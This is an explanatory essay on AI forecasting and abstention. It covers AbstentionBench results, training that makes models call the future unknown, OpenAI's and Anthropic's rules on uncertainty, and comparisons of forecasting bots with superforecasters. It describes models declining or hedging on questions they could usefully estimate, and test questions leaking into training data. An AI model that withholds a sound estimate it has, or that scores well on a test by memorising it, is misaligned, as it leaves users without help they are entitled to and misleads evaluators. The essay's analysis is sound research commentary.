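The researchers were surprised to find that reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out a long series of steps before it answers, made models abstain less often on unanswerable questions. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that other developers had built them from. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66 percent of unanswerable questions, and its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill, on 46 percent. Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on 71 percent, and its reasoning version, s1.1, on 43 percent. The benchmark's headline figure is an average drop of 24 percent, which these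 scores show to be 24 percentage points, or about a third of the ordinary models' abstentions. On answerable questions, both reasoning versions were somewhat more accurate than the originals.

Models often mention the problem in their written reasoning. Asked how fast a ladder slides down a wall, s1.1 wrote that the question didn't give the ladder's length, then tried several lengths and picked one of the multiple-choice options anyway. For the bolts question, it assumed that an earlier conversation had been about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

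In another example, a man travels partly by train and partly by car, and the problem omits the total distance. The journey takes six and a half hours if he covers 400 km by train, and half an hour longer if he covers 200 km by train. The reasoning model answered that the train goes at 80 km/h and the car at 100. That can't be right, because switching 200 km from train to car makes the journey longer, so the car must be slower. A good response would have said that the car is slower and asked for the total distance. *AbstentionBench* would count this partial answer as an abstention, which seems fair here.

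The researchers suspect that rewarding models in training for verifiably correct answers pushes them towards definite responses, much as Kalai and colleagues argue about grading. They looked for the effect in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The stage that used such rewards lowered average recall from 53 to 51 percent in the smaller model and from 67 to 66 percent in the larger one. These drops are in the predicted direction but far smaller than the 20 and 28 points that the two reasoning models lost, so the rewards can't be the whole explanation unless other developers used them much more heavily.

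The testing method may explain some of the rest. When s1.1 finished reasoning, the researchers inserted "Final Answer:" and had the model continue from there, which makes "I don't know" an awkward continuation. OpenAI's o1, which also reasons at length, averaged 66 percent, the same as the ordinary Llama 3.3.

### What the results say about newer models

The tested models are now old. The newest from OpenAI was o1, from December 2024. By November 2026 the company had released GPT-6.2 and scheduled the retirement of o1's successor, o3, from ChatGPT, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The scores therefore describe models from 2024 and early 2025. The drop after reasoning training is not a fixed property of reasoning models, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often on SimpleQA than o4-mini, an older reasoning model. But SimpleQA's questions have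 known answers, so the comparison doesn't show how newer models handle questions about the future.

Current models could also lose marks for answering some of the 2025 questions correctly. The benchmark takes some of its stale questions from two editions of a dataset, dated October and December 2024, and marks a question as unanswerable if the answer changed between them. A model trained in 2026 may have read the newer answer, and a model with web access can look it up.

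The questions are also public, so developers may have trained on them, on purpose or by accident. Tülu's developers used the training portion of one of the 20 datasets, so the Tülu models were trained on questions similar to those in the test. A higher score in 2026 could come from better judgement or from familiarity with the test. Researchers would need new, private questions to tell which.

### Does "35 percent" count as abstaining?

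*AbstentionBench* defines abstention broadly, to include both saying "I don't know" and "communicating uncertainty or caveats". The definition leaves it unclear whether a forecast, such as a model's reply that there is a 35 percent chance of a rail strike next month, counts as abstention.

Under the judge's instructions, a forecast of 35 percent could count as either an abstention or an answer. The instructions list "high uncertainty" among the signs of abstention and require an explicit expression of uncertainty, which a probability of 35 percent clearly is. But a response that answers the question as written without enough caveats is not an abstention, and a judge could take a bare "35 percent" as a direct answer. That reading would be even stronger if the user had asked how likely a strike was. The instructions don't mention forecasts. The closest guidance is on answers that change with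 time, where an approximate answer with a disclaimer counts as abstaining. None of the published examples contains a probability.

The table shows the verdict the instructions seem to imply for six responses to the strike question. The last column shows whether the traveller described earlier would buy protection after each response. The traveller assumes a 10 percent chance of a strike unless given another estimate, and buys protection only if the chance is above 20 percent.

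| Response | Probable verdict | Traveller's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | Not an abstention | Doesn't buy |
| "Nobody can know that yet" | Abstention | Doesn't buy |
| "It's uncertain and depends on the talks" | Abstention | Doesn't buy |
| "It's uncertain, but I'd say 35 percent" | Abstention | Buys |
| "It's uncertain, but I'd say 3 percent" | Abstention | Doesn't buy |
| "35 percent" | Could go either way | Buys |

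Four of these responses would probably get full marks. One gives the traveller a reason to buy protection, one gives a reason not to, and two give no estimate. The judge is instructed to ignore accuracy when deciding whether a response is an abstention, so the two forecasts earn the same mark even though at least one must be badly wrong. If the judge decides instead that a forecast isn't an abstention, the forecasts fail along with the flat "No", so a model gets no credit for a better estimate either way.

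The judge can only decide whether or not a response is an abstention. The people who checked the judge could label a response a full abstention, a partial abstention or not an abstention, and "partial abstention" would fit a forecast with caveats well.

This matters less for a test whose purpose is to catch invented answers. A model that confidently names the host of the 2050 Olympics has made something up, and the test detects it. The best-scoring model, Qwen 2.5, replied that the Olympic committee hadn't chosen a host yet and usually chooses several years ahead. That is a good answer for most people, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which countries have the best chance.

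Developers' attempts to raise the score can cause problems. The researchers increased abstention with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that tells the model to say "I don't know" rather than guess when there isn't enough evidence for a definitive answer. Nearly every question about the future lacks that evidence. The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models and barely affected precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate.

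Precision falls when a model refuses a question that has a definite answer, but not when it stops estimating the chance of a strike, because the test counts abstention as correct on that question. A developer who watched both figures would conclude that the prompt did almost no harm, even if it had removed every useful forecast.

### Training models to call the future unknown

Developers can also train this preference into a model. Deng and colleagues had a model write most of its own training examples about unanswerable questions. They wrote only five pairs of questions by hand for each of four classes, which they called incomplete, futuristic, incorrect and ambiguous. Each pair had an answerable question and an unanswerable version of it. In one pair, the answerable question is about which fruit is on top of the Wimbledon trophy.

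The model then followed the examples to turn thousands of ordinary questions into unanswerable ones. For the futuristic class, it started from 824 questions. A question about who won a past election, for example, might become one about who will win an election decades from now. The researchers then told the model what was wrong with each new question and asked it to write a response explaining the problem. The model also scored how much each new question and response differed in meaning from the original question and answer, and the researchers discarded pairs that scored too low. They trained the model on the remaining pairs and ran the whole process three times.

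After training, two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, detected every class of unanswerable question better than the original versions did. This training is useful for questions with false premises, because explaining what is wrong with the premise answers the question. But for questions about the future, it teaches a model to stop at "nobody knows yet" instead of forecasting.

Under this method, a response could explain that an event hasn't happened and then give a probability. But no step in the training rewards a good probability, and the filter may discard responses that include one. "Probably the governing party" is more like an answer to the original election question than "nobody can know" is, so a response with an estimate would tend to get a lower difference score, making its pair more likely to be discarded.

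Whether this kind of training makes models worse at forecasting is still an open question. Deng and colleagues tested detection, classification and the quality of the explanations, but not forecast accuracy. Amayuelas and colleagues didn't measure it either when they trained Llama 2 on their own dataset. A simple, direct test would be to ask a model for probabilities before and after the training, on questions whose outcomes the researchers know and the model doesn't, and compare the Brier scores. Researchers could also ask plain yes-or-no questions and count how often the model volunteers an estimate. The training might well reduce how often the model offers estimates more than it reduces their accuracy, because a model can keep the ability to forecast and still learn not to offer forecasts.

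A small change to the training data might prevent the problem. The futuristic class includes both questions with a base rate and questions about the remote future, and only the first kind needs a different response. That response should explain the uncertainty and then give an estimate. Deng and colleagues mention other researchers who trained models to attach phrases such as "I'm about 90% confident" to their answers, so the format is already familiar.

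### OpenAI's ranking of answers

Developers also write rules about uncertainty. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. The 2025 version's rule on uncertainty ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI's order improves on right-or-wrong grading, which treats an error and an abstention as equally bad. But whether a model should answer depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which the order doesn't specify. Suppose a model is 65 percent sure that there won't be a strike. It can say "no", say "probably not", or give no answer. The table shows three invented sets of values that all follow OpenAI's order.

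| Outcome | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hedged and right | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −2 | −8 | −9 |
| Confident and wrong | −10 | −80 | −10 |
| **Best response at 65%** | "Probably not" | No answer | "No" |

Under set A, "probably not" has an expected value of 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 2 = 4.5, and a flat "no" has 3. Set B penalizes even hedged errors heavily, so "probably not" comes to −1.5 and "no" to −21.5, and the model should stay silent. Under set C, a hedge loses most of the credit for a right answer and barely reduces the penalty for a wrong one, so "probably not" comes to −2.5 and the flat "no" is best at 3.

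More generally, let a hedged right answer gain *G* points and a hedged wrong one lose *L*, with no answer worth 0. Hedging then scores better on average than not answering when the chance of being right is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). OpenAI's order requires only that *G* and *L* are positive, so this threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. It is 20 percent in set A and 80 percent in set B. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the penalty.

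A forecast doesn't fit OpenAI's ranking, since a forecast of 35 percent isn't wrong just because a strike follows. Suppose the model gives this forecast for 100 possible strikes and 35 take place. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a grader using the ranking would have to read each one as "probably not" and mark 65 as hedged right answers and 35 as hedged wrong ones. With the values in set A, the total score is 65 × 8 − 35 × 2 = 450.

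If the model had said "10 percent" all 100 times, its forecasts would have been much too low, but the grader would still have read them as "probably not" and the total would still have been 450. The Brier score, where lower is better, would be about 0.23 for the 35 percent forecasts and 0.29 for the 10 percent ones. The grader could not mark a 50 percent forecast right or wrong, because it favors neither outcome.

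The Spec also steers models, by default, towards ordinary language rather than percentages. This leaves out what the traveller with a threshold of 20 percent needs to know, because "probably not" is equally true of a 35 percent chance and a 10 percent chance.

The default is weak, though. OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction in the Spec one of five levels of authority. Instructions at the lowest level are called guidelines, and a model may set them aside based on context, even if no one tells it to. For example, a guideline discourages swearing, but a user who asks for a realistic pirate has overridden it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz) records that "Express uncertainty" was a guideline in the February 2025 version. A user who asks "What are the chances of a strike?" has therefore given the model enough reason to reply with a number. A user who asks "Will there be a strike?" has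 not clearly done so, though a number may be just as useful to them.

### Changes to the Spec in 2026

OpenAI revised the Spec at least twice in 2026. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). It also removed guidance meant for models that don't reason before they answer.

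OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a larger update in October, which reorganised the spec around five values. The aim was for models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. The update also changed some defaults and dropped most of the detailed style guidance. A preference for words over percentages is close to a style rule, so the 2025 wording may not reflect what OpenAI asks of its models now.

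Two of the five values bear on forecasts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as including truthfulness about the model's uncertainty, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that has a sound estimate of 35 percent and gives it to the traveller serves both values. "I don't know" would describe the model's uncertainty less completely and give the traveller less information to act on. Neither value specifies how good an estimate has to be before the model should offer it.

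Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. On uncertainty, an example showing that a model shouldn't invent next year's election result would add little. A more useful example would involve a weak 35 percent estimate and a user who has money at stake, because it would show whether OpenAI wants its models to favor forecasting or declining.

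Models may also depart from the Spec. OpenAI said in the 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully follow it. In March 2026 the company introduced a set of tests, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a way to measure how well models follow the Spec. If the Spec's rules don't distinguish a good probability from a poor one, a model can score high on these tests and still forecast badly.

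### Anthropic's rule on confidence

In its constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should act and why, Anthropic instead asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. More broadly, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

The constitution's rule fits forecasts better than a ranking of right and wrong answers does. If Claude estimates a 35 percent chance of a strike, a flat "no" conveys too much confidence. "I have no idea" conveys too little, and *AbstentionBench* cannot penalise that. "35 percent" conveys the right amount, and "probably not, but a strike is a real possibility" might too, depending on how the user reads it.

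The rule governs how Claude reports its confidence, but it can't make that confidence accurate. A model that is 90 percent sure of things that turn out true 60 percent of the time could report its confidence faithfully and still mislead people who rely on it. The constitution therefore also needs Claude to be calibrated.

Training can also lead a model to understate its confidence. Suppose a developer trained a model on thousands of examples in which the correct reply to any question about the future was to explain why nobody knows. The model might still give a sound estimate when pressed, but by default it would convey less confidence than it had. This would break Anthropic's rule, even though the model would score well on an abstention test.

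## How well can models forecast future events?

A model fails its user if it withholds a sound estimate of how likely a strike is or offers a poor one. Researchers judge models' estimates mainly by comparing them with people's, because a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, depends heavily on how predictable the events were. They usually compare models with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

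The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators identified the first superforecasters in a 2010s tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Research since then has found that the pooled forecasts of many people often beat experts, and that a few individuals consistently beat even the pool, according to *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). It has also found that specialists often forecast badly in their own subject, and that a person who forecasts well in one field may not do so in another. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's research, reports in *Not So Fast* (2026) that teams did consistently better than individuals in a randomised trial.

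### How a forecasting system works

Most AI forecasting systems are ordinary language models inside a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a research process to answer questions such as whether rail workers will strike next month.

The system first breaks the question into smaller ones, such as when the union votes, whether talks have resumed, and how often similar disputes have ended in a strike. It turns these into searches and throws out old or irrelevant articles. One of the most accurate systems, from the company Cassi AI, works this way. In the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, the model chooses each search based on what it has already found. After finding an article about a ballot, it might look up the union's previous ballots.

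The model then has to turn the evidence into a number. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives all its own bots the same prompt. Before stating a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. Metaculus also instructs it to give extra weight to the status quo. A base rate also helps. If three in ten disputes at this stage ended in a strike, the model can start at 30 percent and adjust for the news.

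A single run is unreliable because the model may miss an important article, rely on the wrong base rate, or produce an odd answer by chance. Developers therefore run the model several times and combine the results, and a simple average is hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues had another model read all the forecasts and produce a final one, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average. They got better results from a supervisor model that looks for points where the runs disagree and searches further to settle them before it gives a forecast.

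The last step corrects for bias. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge towards 50 percent, giving something like 60 percent to events that should get 85. They correct this with Platt scaling, which in its simplest form raises the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 2, a forecast of 60 percent (odds of 1.5 to 1) becomes 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. A forecast of 10 percent becomes about 1 percent, and 50 percent stays the same. The developer has to choose the power using past forecasts with known outcomes, because moving an overconfident model's forecasts further from 50 percent makes them worse. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) lists overconfidence among the faults that forecasting systems still sometimes have.

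*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mathematically separates two causes of bad forecasts. The *information gap* is the loss from not finding evidence that was available when the forecast was made. The *reporting gap* is the loss from stating a different probability from the one the system's evidence supports. Under a proper scoring rule, the two add up to the total avoidable loss. A better search engine can narrow the information gap, but it can't stop a model from stating a probability that its evidence doesn't support.

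Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search and forecast on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, scoring each forecast against the outcome. On later events, from March to May 2026, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.731 before training. (This version of the score adds the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2.) Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the untrained model. Tests that swapped the evidence and the model reading it showed that training had improved both the model's search for evidence and its forecasts from that evidence.

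### ForecastBench

Tests on past events can overstate a model's forecasting ability, because the model may have read about the outcome in training or may find it in a search. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids this by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger wrote in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the test gives models 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks and updates their scores nightly as the outcomes become known.

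Half of the questions are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from regularly updated records. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a particular 30-day period. The other half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel, including at least one death, between June and September 2025. A model that is good with statistics has an advantage on the dataset questions. Market questions more often concern one-off events and call for judgement.

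ForecastBench now reports scores on the Brier Index, calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Someone who always answers 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50, while a perfect forecaster gets 100. Forecasters answer different sets of questions, so ForecastBench first adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it compares each forecaster's Brier score with the market's score on the same questions.

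In October 2025, superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected models to catch up in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

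A system that is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters may still be less accurate than they are. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is too high to show that superforecasters are better, though the evidence still leans in their favour. The evidence for the models was stronger on dataset questions, where 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above them.

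Ordinary models do much worse without help. ForecastBench runs its own test models without tools or news, twice on the same market questions, once with the market's price in the prompt and once without it. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens corresponds roughly to a 36 percent chance. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the results with simply repeating the market's price. The table gives scores on market questions as of August 2026.

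| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50 percent | 50 |
| Ordinary models, no price | 51.5 |
| Ordinary models, given the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price it was given | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Perfect forecaster | 100 |

Without seeing a market price, the ordinary models scored little better than if they had answered 50 percent every time. When they were given the price, they scored worse than if they had just repeated it, so on average their adjustments made the forecasts worse. These figures are medians over many runs, so the newest models may well do better.

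### Professionals against bots

Metaculus holds a contest each season in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then pools ten professionals into one team and the ten bots that did best on other questions into another.

For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of b/p, where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70 percent chance, the bots typically gave it about 57 percent.

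| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that professionals beat the models by 0.26 points a question in the latest contest. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would nearly always differ by at least that much. The small change since spring could also easily be chance, but the models' improvement over 2025 could not. The 95 percent interval ran from −28.63 to −11.41 in the second quarter of 2025 and from −4.87 to 2.37 in Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*.

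Individually, the best professionals still have an edge over the bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Pooling forecasts seems to help the bots a good deal, but only if the pool is selective. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

In spring, when the bots and the professionals nearly tied overall, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but led on numerical ones. There were only 21 numerical questions, so the lead may not last.

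The results of Metaculus's own bots show how much a scaffold adds. Each bot combines a well-known model with a summary of the news and the standard prompt, and one of them had reached the top ten in every previous tournament. In spring 2026 none did, and only the best, which used GPT-5.1, reached the top 20. Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* suggests that once every entrant has access to a leading model, differences in performance come from what developers build around it. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

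The bots may also stop improving at about the human level. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance and people are already close to the limit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which quotes the prediction, there should be a decisive answer within two years. A draw between bots and people in 2026 fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but it also fits steady improvement that happens to be crossing the human level now.

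### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the result, objected to the ForecastBench announcement within about a week. It complained, among other things, that the human scores are out of date. They come from a single round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to revise their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and today they could also use AI for research. The institute warns that its statistical comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

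Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, though nobody had changed a forecast. Dominus traced the fall to the adjustment for difficulty. On the questions they forecast, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their lead is fixed at 0.0173. The index subtracts that lead from the market's average score over all questions, which had risen by more than a third as harder questions entered the pool. It is therefore hard to tell who improved by comparing index values from different months.

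ForecastBench's superforecaster baseline dates from 2024, which may put today's models at a disadvantage. The benchmark measures all forecasters against market prices, and if those prices have become more accurate since 2024, the models face a harder comparison than the superforecasters did. The Metaculus contests avoid this problem because people and bots forecast in the same season. Good Judgment cites those contests as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but isn't true of either contest in 2026.

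The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment has published its own comparison, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). On the eve of the election, its forecasts for 16 races had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. This shows that superforecasters can still beat a busy market. But the 16 races shared the same national swing, so they were not independent tests, and the comparison included no AI system.

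Another complaint is that models copy market forecasts. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5 did this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 decision, keeping their forecast of a cut at 100 percent while the market's was in the low 90s. That is thin evidence, because a 92 percent forecast of something that happens scores only 0.0064 worse than a perfect forecast on the Brier score.

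Copying can't fully explain the best results, since an entry that only copied the prices would have scored 70.9 in August and Cassi's system scored 76.6. (The superforecasters had also seen the prices.) Copying may explain much of the rest. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus thinks it is reasonable to test them alone because other people had named them before the analysis. After correcting for all 527 tests, however, no entry demonstrably beat the price.

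Alur and colleagues offer better evidence that a system can add information of its own. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster was slightly less accurate than the market. But combining its forecasts with the market's prices gave more accurate predictions than the prices alone, which could not happen if the system had only repeated those prices.

A system that copies a market price can give a user a good forecast, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no market. Nobody trades on whether a particular school will close or a small supplier will go bankrupt, so scores that rely on market prices are weak evidence of how well a system forecasts such events.

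Good Judgment also objects to the questions themselves. ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is mostly a matter of sports statistics, while clients of a forecasting company tend to ask about new situations with little data. Alur and colleagues criticize ForecastBench's questions on chess ratings and Metaculus's questions on podcast rankings on similar grounds.

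The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to every question in these contests. Metaculus also asked in spring whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March, which investors wanted to know. Systems can also find evidence on unfamiliar subjects. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a Metaculus question. Good Judgment has proposed a contest in which decision-makers supply the questions, and people and models can keep updating their forecasts. Until someone runs such a contest, it will be hard to know how much less accurate forecasts are on the questions that matter most to institutions.

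### "What if" questions

Many decisions depend on a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a government may want to know how likely a rail strike is if it raises its pay offer by 2 percent. A model that is good at forecasting strikes can still be poor at conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, apparently because they hadn't fully understood what a conditional question is. Experts at the institute think models are still behind the best superforecasters and expect gradual improvement. Results from a new test should be available within a few months.

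Conditional questions are also hard to score. For example, a forecast of what will happen if the government raises its offer can't be scored if the government never raises it.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know about cause and effect. In a hypothetical country, for example, the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition has an 80 percent chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 40 percent chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, the chance of a recession the next year is 40 percent if the economy was weak before the election and 10 percent if it was strong.

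In 100 such elections, the opposition wins 40 in a weak economy and 20 in a strong one. A recession follows about 18 of these 60 wins, or 30 percent, and about seven of the opposition's 40 losses, or 17.5 percent. A perfect conditional forecast would therefore give a much higher risk of recession after an opposition win. The example assumes that the winner has no effect on that risk, so a voter would be wrong to blame the opposition for the difference.

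A model could deal with this by forecasting each case separately and comparing outcomes in the same economy, where the gap disappears. Ten yes-or-no background factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people but feasible for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, according to Alexander, but no study has measured how well it works. The method also fails if the model leaves out a factor that matters.

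Causal forecasts are difficult to test in the real world because history happens only once, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play it forward many times to see what difference the decision makes. Success in the game wouldn't prove that a model can forecast the effects of a tax cut. But if a model does much worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones even in the game, people should be wary of its policy advice.

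### Distant dates

A system built in 2026 can have a track record on events from that year, but nobody can score its forecasts for 2040 yet. Metaculus's contests use questions that resolve within months. ForecastBench includes some questions about more distant dates, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, but we don't yet know which forecasters are good at those.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, after philanthropists started a project to end them. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. It gave a probability of 7 percent, and its rationale was that several difficult things would all have to go right, from the vaccines to the public's willingness to use nasal sprays. Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster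 gave between 5 and 10 percent.

The agreement is reassuring about the method, since three independent attempts could have produced very different forecasts. It is weaker evidence about 2040, because forecasters who read the same sources and share the same assumptions can all be wrong together. One such assumption is explicit in the output of FutureSearch's system, which describes the goal as extremely ambitious without a transformative acceleration from AI. How well such a forecast can be checked before its date is a separate problem.

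### Forecasting AI itself

Forecasters with otherwise excellent records have been weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander recounts that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI's models solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

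One such miss doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. But the forecast's Brier score was 0.9025, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, and other forecasters had been just as doubtful. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock and Karger (2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts. The median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is about 6 percent a year if the chance is the same in each of the 15 years.

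More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were even more doubtful, with a median forecast of about 2054 for solving an open problem of this sort. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this survey with other forecasts and finds that they also underestimated progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 94 percent by September.

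These misses are correlated, because a faster trend since 2024 would raise mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue together, and a forecaster who expected the older, slower trend would underestimate all three. Todd admits to choosing forecasts between the two trends. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did something similar in January when forecasting the length of software tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, the estimate for the best model had risen from about five hours to about 12, although the new figure was very uncertain.

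Some well-known forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. They later put it at about 75 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections from benchmark results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

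Whether people overestimate or underestimate AI seems to depend on what they are forecasting. They have tended to underestimate how well it would do on tests and mathematics problems, and some have overestimated how well it would do in messy everyday work. Making every AI forecast more optimistic would therefore improve some and make others worse.

The exact wording of a question can matter as much as the trend. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast from only 17 people was December 2035. A proof in September 2026 could count against the 5 percent forecast and still leave this question open, because journals may take years to publish it.

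### Which future questions should a model forecast?

Models have their best record on questions with a clear outcome, a date less than about a year away, and plenty of published evidence, such as whether a rail strike will go ahead next month, who will win an upcoming national election, or what the next inflation figure will be. A good system that can search current news and combine several runs has about as much basis for giving a probability as a professional forecaster does. The fact that nobody can know the answer yet is a poor reason to decline such questions, because a sound forecast can be useful to the user.

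Models have weaker grounds for forecasting when a question is conditional, or when it is local and has no market and little news coverage. A model can still use the failure rate of similar firms to estimate the chance that a small supplier will go bankrupt, and it should state that basis. For questions about 2040 or AI progress, a range will usually be more honest than a single figure. When someone asks what a policy would *cause*, reporting only what tends to accompany it does not answer the question.

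A chat model answering without search cannot be assumed to forecast as well as the specialised systems. It runs once, nobody checks for a bad run or corrects for hedging, and it has no information from after its training data end. The closest measurement is from ForecastBench, where ordinary models scored 51.5 on market questions when given neither the market price nor any news. ForecastBench asked those models for a probability, and a model asked only "Will there be a strike?" may deliberate less.

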